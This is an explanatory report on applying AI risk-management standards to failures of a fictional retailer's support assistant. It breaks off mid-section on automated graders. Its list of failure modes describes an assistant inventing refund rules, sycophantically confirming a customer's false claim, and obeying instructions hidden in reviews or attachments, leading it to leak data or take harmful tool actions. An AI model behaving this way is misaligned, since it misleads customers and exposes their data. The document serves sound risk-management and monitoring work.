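# Applying AI risk management standards to operational failures of deployed language models

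## The standards and what counts as an operational failure

AI risk management means identifying how an AI system could fail or have unintended effects, deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and acting on the rest. Standards bodies and governments have published several documents on how to do this, nearly all of which address AI in general, from fraud detectors to medical scanners. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text. An organisation that deploys one therefore has to work out how the general instructions apply to the particular ways the model can fail.

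An operational failure is behaviour of a deployed model, or of the system around it, that departs from what its operator intended or is allowed to accept. For example, if a retailer instructed its support assistant to talk customers out of refunds they are legally owed, the assistant would be failing even when it behaved as intended, because the retailer is not allowed to accept that behaviour.

### A refund rule that does not exist

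A fictional online retailer runs its customer support assistant on a language model rented from an outside supplier. The retailer accepts returns of unopened goods within 30 days. A customer asks about returning a coffee machine that arrived seven weeks ago and has been opened and used. The assistant replies that customers may return opened appliances within 60 days for a full refund. The retailer has no such rule. The customer posts the machine back, the warehouse refuses it, and the customer complains, attaching a copy of the chat.

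*Risk management* (ISO 31000), a 2018 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines three terms that are useful for analyzing an operational failure. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives.

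The refund case has at least three risk sources: the returns policy is missing from the material the assistant can consult, the model tends to fill such gaps with plausible text, and nobody checks answers before customers see them. The event is the false statement to this customer on this day. The consequences include a refund or a dispute, some hours of staff time, the customer's wasted postage and possibly a legal claim. The event is one instance of a failure mode, a recurring way of failing, which in this case is inventing facts.

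ISO 31000 defines eight terms, but "failure mode" is not among them. Engineers use it for the ways a component can break. The term is also needed for language models, because the same failure mode can have different consequences and different failure modes can have the same consequence. A model that invents a shop's opening hours causes a nuisance, but if it invents safety advice about an electric heater, someone could get burned. A customer can obtain a refund that the retailer does not owe because the model made up a rule, gave in when the customer insisted, or followed an instruction someone hid in a document it read. A risk register with one line and one rating for "hallucination" would not show the difference in severity or the other causes of the refund.

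The remedies also differ. Giving the assistant the current returns policy removes a risk source, while honouring the mistaken promise changes the consequence for the customer. Neither stops the model from inventing facts on other subjects. ISO also notes that an event can itself be a risk source and that consequences can cascade. For example, if the customer posts the chat on a forum, other customers may claim the same 60 days.

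### The ISO 31000 process

ISO wrote this risk management process for any organisation and any type of risk, and nothing in it concerns AI. The organisation sets the scope, context and criteria, then assesses risks in three steps (identification, analysis and evaluation) and treats them. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, monitors the process and its results, and keeps records. ISO presents the steps in sequence but says they are iterative in practice.

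Scope is what the exercise covers. The retailer might include the assistant, the model behind it, the help pages it reads and the staff who take over difficult chats. Context is the environment in which these operate, inside and outside the organisation, including consumer law, the contract with the model supplier and the support team's workload. The criteria set how much and what type of risk the organisation will take relative to its objectives, how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how it will account for several risks that occur together or in sequence. ISO says the criteria should be set at the beginning, though they can be revised later. Setting them early helps prevent the retailer from choosing a limit that it already knows the assistant meets.

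Identification means finding and describing risks, whether or not the organisation controls their sources. That condition is especially important for language models because the retailer cannot retrain the supplier's model, and probably cannot inspect it, but still has to list what the model might do. ISO also tells organisations to consider the limits of their knowledge and the assumptions of the people identifying the risks. This is useful here because staff who know the real returns policy may not think to ask about one that does not exist.

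Analysts estimate how likely an event is, how large its consequences would be and how well the existing controls work, and they judge how much confidence these estimates deserve. ISO's term "likelihood" covers both measured frequencies and considered guesses. Before launch the retailer may have only guesses, but afterwards it can sample chats and count false statements about policy. Analysts should record their assumptions and the limits of their methods and report both to the decision-makers. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially when the consequences would be severe. It recommends combining techniques in such cases, which is sound advice but lacks detail.

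Evaluation means comparing the result of the analysis with the criteria. The organisation may then do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, keep its existing controls, or reconsider its objectives. People tend to forget the last option. For example, a retailer that wanted an assistant to answer every question might settle for one that answers only questions about deliveries.

For treatment, ISO lists seven options, and the refund case has room for all of them:

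- avoid the risk, by taking refund questions away from the assistant
- take more risk to pursue an opportunity, for instance by letting the assistant issue small refunds itself to save staff time
- remove a risk source, by supplying the current policy
- change the likelihood, with a filter that blocks any answer citing a return period not found in the policy
- change the consequences, by honouring mistaken promises up to a fixed sum
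- share the risk, through insurance or a term in the supplier's contract
- retain the risk by informed decision

ISO warns that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed and that a treatment can bring in new risks. The filter on return periods, for example, might also block correct answers and send those customers to the telephone queue. So the organisation checks whether the treatment worked and decides whether it can accept the residual risk. If it cannot, it treats the risk again. If no treatment is sufficient, it records the risk and keeps it under review.

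Monitoring and review apply to every stage, with named people responsible. This matters more for a rented language model than for most equipment, because the supplier can change the model without any action by the retailer. ISO asks organisations to consider how sensitive information is when they decide which records to create and keep. Chat logs are the best evidence of what an assistant told people, but they also contain a lot of personal data.

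An organisation could follow all of these steps carefully and never learn that language models invent rules. ISO 31000 gives the order of work and the kinds of factor to consider, so the organisation has to learn about the failures from another source.

### What the other documents add, and how far they bind

ISO 31000 is not itself binding. ISO describes it as guidance that organisations can use in an audit programme but not for certification. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. By June 2026, ISO had closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third edition. The 2018 edition remains current until the third is published.

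ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner for electrical and information technology.) Like ISO 31000, it is guidance, in this case for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Its clauses match those of ISO 31000 one for one, and some add material specific to AI. For three of the eight principles of risk management, the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

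Some of the additions apply directly to a support assistant. ISO/IEC warns that historical information about AI can be scarce and that expectations can change quickly, which makes any estimate based on past incidents less reliable. It suggests that users of AI systems keep records of their use over the system's whole lifetime. It also has organisations consider how AI, particularly AI that continues to learn, affects their ability to meet contractual obligations and guarantees. A false refund promise is a small example of this issue. Annexes list common objectives and risk sources and match the process to the life cycle of an AI system.

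ISO/IEC 42001, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation directs its work with AI. These requirements cover risk criteria and responsibilities, among other things. An outside body can audit an organisation against them and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the management system and doesn't guarantee any answer the assistant gives. A certified retailer may well run an assistant that makes up rules, though it ought to have someone whose job is to notice. ISO/IEC deliberately left out specific guidance on processes such as risk management and expects organisations to take it from other standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 can be used together fairly naturally.

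In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion Generative AI Profile in July 2024. Both are voluntary. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which include much the same work as the ISO process but organize it differently. The profile addresses language models more directly than the ISO and IEC texts do. It describes twelve risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), including "confabulation", NIST's word for invented facts. The list also includes environmental impacts and access to information about weapons, but it has no separate heading for sycophancy or for faults in the equipment that runs a model.

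The document most closely tied to law is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228. The two European standards committees wrote it at the European Commission's request to support the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The draft is mainly for providers, the organisations that place an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide what levels are acceptable.

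Once finished, the draft standard would have only indirect legal force. The duty to manage risk comes from Article 9 of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that high-risk systems conforming to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may also prove compliance another way, without that presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a news item on the work of the European Trade Union Confederation, therefore overstates the standard's force when it says that all high-risk systems in the EU "will need to demonstrate conformity with its requirements". A shop's refund assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk class, so the retailer would use the draft only as a source of methods.

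iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, shows that the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's news item gives the end of July as its close. The comment period for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, was from 11 September to 11 November. In its update of 21 October 2026, the European Parliament listed one harmonised standard for the Act as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

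iTeh gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. The record so far is not encouraging, since the committees missed deadlines of April 2025 and August 2025 for the whole set of standards. They do now have a shortcut. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a positive enquiry can allow them to skip the formal vote, in which case comments from the enquiry wait for the next version. The quality management standard went to a formal vote anyway, so prEN 18228 may do the same. If it does skip the vote, organisations will receive a first edition with known objections still open and should expect a second one before long.

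The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the supporting standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard without modification in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

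Another draft, ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, is meant to cover objectives, risk sources, analysis and treatment. Its committee-draft ballot began on 8 May 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it at that stage in June. It too will be guidance, and it has several stages left before publication.

### Two meanings of risk

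These documents define risk differently. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any departure, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. In ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC shortens this to "effect of uncertainty" but still includes both good and bad effects. In prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. Harm here means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect any of these.

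The two standards therefore have different purposes. ISO 31000 is for managing risk that organisations face, while CEN-CENELEC states that prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Four things the retailer's assistant might do show how much the two meanings of risk can differ.

| What happens | Effect on the retailer's objectives (ISO 31000) | Harm to people (prEN 18228) |
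|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a refund rule and the retailer pays out | Counts, as an unplanned cost | Normally does not count |
| The assistant settles twice as many chats as planned | Counts, as a welcome effect | Does not count |
| The assistant gives one customer's address to another | Counts, through fines and lost trust | Counts, as harm to privacy and perhaps safety |
| The assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe | Counts, through liability | Counts, as possible injury |

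Both approaches identify a risk in the last two rows, but they may rate it very differently. A leaked address might cost the retailer little but put a customer who is hiding from a violent partner in serious danger. The approaches also differ on how to treat risk. Insurance against claims reduces the retailer's loss but doesn't help the person with the burn. Taking more risk to pursue an opportunity makes sense when the effects can be good as well as bad, but it makes little sense when risk means harm to someone else.

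ISO/IEC 23894 warns in a note that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion when organisations try to set up a process, but it does not resolve the difference. An organisation that works with both families of standards does best to rate each failure twice, once for the consequences to itself and once for the consequences to the people affected, because a single score will hide one of the two. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this by requiring an impact assessment of AI systems as well as a risk assessment.

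### The main failure modes

None of this says how a language model in service goes wrong. The following modes account for most of what an operator has to plan for:

- Invented facts: the model states something false as fluently as it states something true, like the 60-day rule.
- Sycophancy: the model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. A customer insists that a manager promised a refund, and the assistant confirms it.
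- Prompt injection: the model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read, such as a product review containing an order to hand out discount codes.
- Data disclosure: the assistant reveals information to someone with no right to it, such as another customer's order history.
- Change after a model update: the supplier alters or replaces the model, and instructions and checks that used to work no longer do.
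- Serving faults: the machines and software that run the model time out, cut answers short or send requests to the wrong version, so that a good model gives bad service.
- Harmful tool actions by agents: an agent, a model that acts through tools such as running code or changing records, does damage with them. It refunds the wrong order or deletes an account.

This is a working list, and one entry, change after a model update, differs in kind from the others. The update is strictly an event, and a risk source for later events, and the retailer usually notices some other failure mode becoming more common. It needs its own entry because the retailer's earlier test results are no longer good evidence once the model is updated, and the retailer may not know when that happened.

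One event can also involve several failure modes. Suppose a file attached to a returns request contains a hidden instruction, and an agent follows it by emailing a stranger the details of someone else's order. This involves prompt injection, a harmful tool action and data disclosure, so whoever keeps the risk register has to decide whether to enter it once or three times.

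## Setting scope, responsibilities and limits before launch

A list of failure modes covers what any language model might do. To manage the risks of its own assistant, the retailer must first decide what the assistant is for, which company is responsible for each part of it, and how much failure is acceptable. Clauses 4.1 (roles), 6.1.1 (risk criteria) and 6.1.4 (impact assessment) of ISO/IEC 42001 deal with these decisions.

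The retailer expects the assistant to handle 200,000 conversations a month about deliveries, returns and products. The assistant reads the retailer's help pages, looks up orders for logged-in customers and opens return requests. Only staff can pay refunds, and the assistant should pass product safety questions to them. A software firm built the assistant on a model that runs on the model supplier's computers. The retailer's staff can edit the help pages and the assistant's instructions.

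### Who is responsible for what

In clause 4.1, ISO/IEC requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and to determine its own roles with respect to them. These roles include provider, producer, customer and partner, and an organisation can have more than one. ISO/IEC counts deployers as producers, even if they have never produced any software. An organisation's roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

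The European draft standard prEN 18228, from CEN-CENELEC, takes its definitions from the EU AI Act and divides the roles differently. A provider may have someone else develop the system that it puts into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The retailer had the assistant developed and runs it under its own brand, so by these definitions it is both provider and deployer. The model supplier is the provider of the model. The software firm may not be a provider, even though it wrote most of the code.

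None of these labels determines who should test for invented refund rules. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) more usefully recommend that a company take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Their University of California, Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to models that can serve many purposes.

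The model's developer should run any test that needs direct access to the model or its training data, such as a test of the limits of the model's knowledge. It should also identify foreseeable misuse and give downstream companies the information they need. Those companies should define the specific context of use, apply the information they receive and ask for more if it is inadequate. A company that trains the model further on its own data should also consider the developer's testing duties, because this training can give the model new capabilities.

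Barrett and colleagues wrote mainly for the developers of the largest models, so a retailer will have no use for much of the profile. The principle still works well for a support assistant. The supplier is best placed to measure how readily the model follows hidden instructions. The software firm can check whether the order lookup ever returns the wrong customer's record. Only the retailer knows its returns policy well enough to judge an answer about refunds.

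Each company's access to the parts of the system affects what it can do. The usual arrangement for a rented model looks like this, though contracts vary:

| Part of the system | Model supplier | Software firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Sees and changes them | No access | No access |
| System prompt, the standing instructions sent with each conversation | Receives it but does not write it | Writes and changes it | Sees and changes it if the software allows |
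| Retrieved documents, such as help pages and order records | Receives the extracts sent to the model | Decides how the software selects them | Writes and corrects them |
| Tool permissions | Receives descriptions of the tools | Connects the tools | Grants access to its order system |
| Logs | Keeps its own records of requests, within the terms of the contract | Keeps the application's logs | Sees what the others share, unless it keeps a copy |

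None of the three companies in this arrangement can see everything. The retailer would recognise the false 60-day promise at once but may never see the conversation. The supplier may hold the text but cannot know that the promise is false. It may also add its own instructions or filters that the other two companies cannot inspect. If the software firm instead ran a model with openly published weights on its own machines, it could see and change the weights and choose when to update them, but it would also take on more of the testing.

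Responsibilities inside the retailer need the same attention. Barrett and colleagues suggest three lines of defence, in which one team does the work, a risk team oversees it and internal audit checks both. A small retailer may not have three teams, but it can at least make sure that the manager whose bonus depends on the number of automated chats doesn't also count the errors.

Once the assistant can act without staff approval, the retailer will need further guidance. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the same Berkeley centre published a separate profile for agents in February 2026, arguing that model-centred approaches do not cover them adequately.

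### What to obtain by contract

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control the outside services that are relevant to its AI management system. A retailer that rents a model cannot control it directly, so it has to rely mostly on contracts.

Notice of changes is probably the most valuable term. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies four changes that alter an agent's risk: a new version of the underlying model, more tools, different credentials and a different environment. Only the new model version comes from the supplier. The software firm may add a tool, and the retailer's own IT department may widen the assistant's access to customer records, so both should have to report such changes to whoever keeps the risk register.

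The retailer also needs the notice early enough to assess a change before it takes effect. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation repeats its risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur, but repeats its impact assessment only at planned intervals or when such changes are proposed. Read literally, an unannounced model update triggers a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. ISO/IEC's separate guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, is stricter. Its final draft recommends completing both assessments before the change takes effect.

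A reasonable set of terms would include:

- advance notice of model changes, a version name to record, and a period in which the old version remains available for comparison
- the model's known limits, relevant test results, and prompt reports of incidents and near misses
- access to logs, with agreed rules on how long each company keeps them and who may read them
- service levels for quality, security and availability
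- the right to evaluate the supplier's processes and to test the service
- a duty to correct faults, and a way to return to an earlier version or turn off a feature

Much of this follows existing guidance. ISO/IEC recommends that organisations obtain adequate documentation from suppliers and require them to take corrective action when a component does not perform as intended. Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's advice on service levels, evaluation rights and fallbacks, and its suggestion to record the version of each underlying model in an inventory of AI systems. Under their guidance, the retailer should also report to the supplier any serious weakness it finds that could affect other users of the model.

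A retailer of ordinary size may have little power to negotiate with a large model supplier and may have to accept its standard terms. It should then record the missing term as a risk source in its register and try to compensate, for instance by asking the assistant the same fifty refund questions every morning and checking whether the answers change. The software firm is likely to be more flexible, and its contract can require it to forward the supplier's notices, which otherwise tend to go to a developer who has left.

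### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 of the ISO/IEC standard requires a process for assessing how an AI system can affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and considers the technical and social setting and applicable law. Defining the intended use is harder for a general-purpose model than for a fraud detector, but the retailer can at least list the three subjects it built the assistant to handle.

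The organisation documents the result and must consider it in its risk assessment. This matters because a retailer that looked only at its own costs would probably rank false refund promises as a bigger risk than leaked addresses. Refund errors are frequent and appear in its accounts, while most of the harm from a leaked address falls on the customer.

ISO/IEC suggests asking whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, or their human rights, and whether it affects society. It also asks organisations to consider the needs of children, older people, people with impairments and workers. For the retailer, this raises some specific questions:

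- Will a customer who is wrongly told that a faulty kettle is not refundable simply give up?
- Can a customer who uses a screen reader get past the assistant to a person?
- Could someone pose as a customer to learn where that customer lives?
- What happens to the jobs of the support staff?

The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 describes a triage in which a short assessment determines whether a system needs a full one. An organisation that limits full assessments to "high-risk" systems should document what it means by the term. The draft also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive uses, meaning those that can have a significant adverse impact on people. Looking up home addresses might qualify, but answering questions about delivery times probably would not. The retailer could therefore give the order lookup a full assessment and cover the rest in a few pages.

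The retailer would have to repeat some of this work if it let the assistant pay refunds itself. ISO/IEC lists a significant change in the level of automation as a possible reason for an assessment, and a wrong answer about a refund has different effects when the money is paid without an employee's involvement.

### Turning a tolerance into a limit

Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria that help an organisation distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assess and treat them. A criterion such as "we have a low tolerance for misinformation" is too vague to do this, because two managers could read the same month of chats and disagree about whether the assistant had met it.

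The retailer can follow Barrett and colleagues' advice on risk tolerance when it sets thresholds. They say that thresholds can be quantitative, qualitative or both, and should reflect widely shared views of what is unacceptable as well as the organisation's own appetite for risk. They also repeat NIST's advice to identify a maximum risk above which the organisation will not launch the system, or will withdraw it early. NIST matches its item on risk tolerance to clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, so thresholds that follow the Berkeley profile can also serve as ISO/IEC risk criteria.

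The retailer might start from the goal that "customers should rarely get wrong information about refunds". It first has to define wrong information, which might be any statement that contradicts the returns policy or the law in force that day, whether or not the customer acts on it. It then chooses a period and counts the conversations that contain at least one such statement, so an error repeated four times to one customer counts once. It also names the person who does the counting and the person who decides what to do if the assistant exceeds the limit.

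The limit needs a number only after that. ISO/IEC suggests basing acceptable values on expert advice and on what the people concerned expect compared with existing practice without AI. The retailer reviews old chats and finds that its staff gave wrong refund information in about 0.2% of them, which would be 400 errors in 200,000 conversations a month. Its support team can trace and correct about 15 cases a working day, or 300 in a month of 20 working days. The retailer sets its limit at the lower figure, 300 wrong refund statements a month, or 0.15% of conversations.

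The rate limit and the count limit are equivalent only at the planned volume. If conversations double in December, a rate of 0.15% permits 600 errors, twice what the support team can correct. If conversations fall to 50,000, a count of 300 permits an error rate of 0.6%, three times the staff's rate. The retailer adopts both limits because the first controls the risk to each customer and the second controls the total harm and the work of repairing it. Each month, it applies whichever is stricter.

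A rate also depends on its denominator. If one conversation in ten concerns refunds, 300 errors are 0.15% of all conversations but 1.5% of the conversations where the error could occur. A customer with a refund question faces the higher rate. The retailer could also lower the overall rate without improving any refund answers, by encouraging more people to ask about deliveries.

The comparison with staff has another weakness. Errors by forty employees tend to be scattered, but a model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. One outdated help page could use up the month's allowance of errors in an afternoon. A monthly limit therefore also needs a daily alarm, perhaps at 15 errors.

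The limit of 300 wrong statements also doesn't distinguish between false promises, which cost the retailer money, and false refusals, which cost the customer money. Standards differ on whether risk means effects on the organisation or harm to people, so the retailer would do well to report the two kinds of error separately, even if it keeps a single limit.

For personal data, the retailer sets a much stricter limit of less than one disclosure of another customer's data a month, or fewer than one in 200,000 conversations (0.0005%). The wording needs to specify whether this limit applies to each month or to the long-run average. A limit on each month allows no disclosures, while a limit on the average would allow 0.9 a month, or about eleven a year. If disclosures occurred independently of each other at that rate, about six months in ten would contain at least one.

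The retailer uses the average to decide whether to launch. After launch, it treats any confirmed disclosure as a breach that someone must investigate that day.

Even a strict count can be misleading when events vary in severity. Revealing one customer's shoe size and sending a stranger a file of 5,000 addresses each count as one disclosure. For the worst outcomes, the retailer needs a limit that a single event can breach, such as "no disclosure that could put a person in physical danger". Testing cannot show that such an event will never happen, so the limit mainly guides decisions. Before launch, the retailer can use it to decide whether the assistant needs to see home addresses at all. After launch, one confirmed case is enough reason to turn off the order lookup, however good the monthly figures are.

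Barrett and colleagues recommend a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold of unacceptable risk, particularly for models that may have unknown properties. Engineers similarly design a bridge for more than its expected load. The retailer can apply this by investigating at 200 refund errors a month instead of waiting for 300. A margin is harder to apply to disclosures, because even one is unacceptable and no lower count can serve as a warning. The retailer has to create that margin by giving the assistant less access than it could safely use.

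### Who should choose the level

The retailer chose all these numbers itself, which the standards allow. prEN 18228 requires objective criteria without fixing any levels, but CEN-CENELEC places some conditions on the choice. The draft requires a management policy on establishing the criteria and has separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Annexes cover interference with fundamental rights and the objective evidence behind the criteria. Providers must also consider the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice. If comparable assistants gave wrong refund information in 0.1% of conversations, a provider would struggle to justify a limit of 5%.

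There are good practical reasons to leave the level open. prEN 18228 applies to AI systems in general, and no single error rate could suit both a shopping assistant and a system that screens job applicants. Unlike a committee, the organisation knows its volume, its customers and its capacity to correct mistakes. Models improve quickly and standards take a long time to produce, so any figure a committee agreed on would probably be out of date by the time it was published. Organisations might also treat the figure as a target and stop improving once they reached it.

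The main objection is that the organisation choosing the limit saves money when the limit is loose, while other people bear part of the harm. Two retailers could follow the same process, with one accepting 300 wrong refund statements a month and the other 10,000, and a customer could not tell which was which. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a similar problem in banking, where customers, boards and examiners all depend on the bank's own judgement and its description of itself, and regulators have little ability to compare deployments. In April 2026, the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance, which leaves banks with even more discretion.

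Some of the Berkeley researchers call for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority to enforce them, in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press). The proposal covers developers of general-purpose models, whose failures can spread to thousands of applications. It would not set limits for individual deployments, such as how many refund errors a retailer should accept.

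The argument for discretion is strongest where the organisation bears the loss, as when the retailer risks paying refunds it does not owe. It is much weaker for false refusals and leaked addresses, because the customers who bear those losses had no part in choosing the limit. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends dialogue with the people an AI system affects, and a retailer could put its proposed limits to a consumer group before launch. It could also publish them so that customers could at least compare shops.

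The law sets some limits that risk criteria cannot relax. Disclosing one customer's data may be unlawful even if it happens only once that year, and a customer who is owed a refund is still owed it even if the month's error count is within the accepted limit.

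## Finding failures while the model is in use

A limit of 300 wrong refund statements a month is useful only if somebody notices them. Before launch, an organisation can work forward from what the assistant is for to the ways it might fail. Once the assistant is in real use, the organisation can also work back from an odd chat, log entry or complaint to the failure mode behind it, which can reveal failures that nobody expected.

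### Working forward from the intended use

Published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to more than a thousand, with little guidance on which entries apply to a particular system. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) address this problem for IBM Research in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, arguing that how a model is used determines which risks matter. For example, an occasional false summary matters much more to someone signing a contract than to someone choosing a film.

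Their framework divides a deployment into six entities, each of which can bring its own risks:

- the use case, meaning the general domain, such as customer service
- the use, meaning the specific problem, such as answering questions about returns
- the context, including who uses the system and where its output goes
- the data that trained or fine-tuned the model
- the model itself
- the prompt, meaning everything the model receives as input, including its standing instructions

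For each risk, the organisation also needs to know who can identify it and at what stage. The questions have to make sense to people who know little about AI risk.

Piorkowski and colleagues tried out the design on five risks, including hallucination and prompt injection. Five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, listed fourteen conditions under which a risk might apply, and the team turned these into three questionnaires. A product owner can answer the first when defining the use. Data scientists answer the other two when they choose a model and when they adapt it to that use.

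The paper's example is a chatbot in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner says that people will write to the chatbot and see its replies, and that some of them could be malicious outsiders. Together, these answers indicate a potential risk of prompt injection. A data scientist then checks whether the model's developer screened the training data for hateful content. If the documentation doesn't cover this, the paper suggests flagging toxic output anyway, but leaves that decision to the organisation.

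The retailer would give the same three answers and get the same flag. It would also get a flag for hallucination, because one condition is that the input includes text written by people. Nearly every chatbot meets that condition, so the flag doesn't help the retailer predict where its assistant will invent things. The retailer needs its own question, such as "What do customers ask about that our help pages don't cover?" Comparing last year's support requests with the help pages would probably have revealed that the returns policy was missing.

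The framework produces only "potential risks", which people still have to review for relevance and priority. It leaves out risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs. None of the five risks in the trial belonged to the monitoring stage, so the questionnaires would not have led the retailer to expect an unannounced model update or a fault in the supplier's servers.

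### What NIST found about monitoring

The most detailed survey of the problems of working back from observed behaviour is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from US federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

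| Category | What it checks | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refund answers that match the policy |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Timeouts and answers cut short |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is good | Whether customers realise they can ask for a person |
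| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Hidden instructions in product reviews |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and rules | Whether answers respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people more widely | Whether customers give up valid claims |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A false refund rule, for example, could fall under functionality, human factors or compliance. The table is therefore more useful for finding what nobody is monitoring than for counting errors. Operational and compliance monitoring received the least attention in both the workshops and the papers.

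Practitioners said they lacked trusted guidance about what to measure, which tools to use and what to do after finding an anomaly. Good measures are hard to standardise because they depend heavily on how the model is used. For example, a count of wrong refund periods is useful to the retailer but not to a hospital.

Deployers cannot see inside the model, and developers often do not know how their customers use it. Privacy commitments can prevent these companies from sharing logs that would help them find failures. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot monitor.

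Logging is difficult when a system runs across many machines and services, because each keeps its own records and someone has to combine them. The retailer's records are also divided among three companies.

Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Detecting it requires a baseline, a threshold for action and correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. Those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the retailer did not measure the assistant's accuracy in the first month, it will struggle to show in the sixth month that accuracy has fallen.

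The report records what practitioners find hard. It doesn't estimate how common each problem is or recommend particular methods, and it leaves open who should monitor, how often, and how to combine automated and human checks. The retailer has to answer these questions itself by choosing among six kinds of signal.

### Random samples checked by people

Suppose the retailer draws 500 conversations at random each month, and support staff compare every statement about refunds with the returns policy. Human checks like this are still common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated a deployed or pilot system, 74% used human checks and 52% used automated graders.

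Reviewers who know the policy can catch invented facts and sycophancy, which are visible in the text. They can also catch failures that software does not flag. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures of one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one case, an error page ended up in the system's stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report on a "platform crisis" that had not happened. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, which had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that half an hour of reading a week continued to find more than the automation did for another two months.

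Wu studied a single system, which Wu also owns, and included only failures that the automated checks had missed at first. The study is good evidence that reading finds failures that tests miss, but it can't show what share of all failures the tests catch.

Random samples are likely to miss rare failures. If the assistant disclosed another customer's data once in a month, a random sample of 500 from that month's 200,000 conversations would have a 0.25% chance of including it. Even if refund errors reached the limit of 300, the sample would contain fewer than one on average. The retailer would do better to sample mostly conversations about refunds, plus a few others in case they contain unexpected problems.

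Reviewing 500 conversations a month takes 25 hours at three minutes each, and staff have to read private messages to do it. Removing names and addresses protects customers, but it can keep reviewers from seeing that an address belonged to someone else.

### Automated graders

An automated grader is a language model that reads another model's output and judges it. It can read all 200,000 conversations and, given the returns policy, catch many false refund statements and some sycophancy. Without the policy, it cannot identify the 60-day rule as false.

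Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 300 of the 200,000 conversations contain a refund error, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the good conversations. It would flag 270 bad conversations and 1,997 good ones. The error rate calculated from these flags would be 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%, and staff would need about 113 hours to check them.

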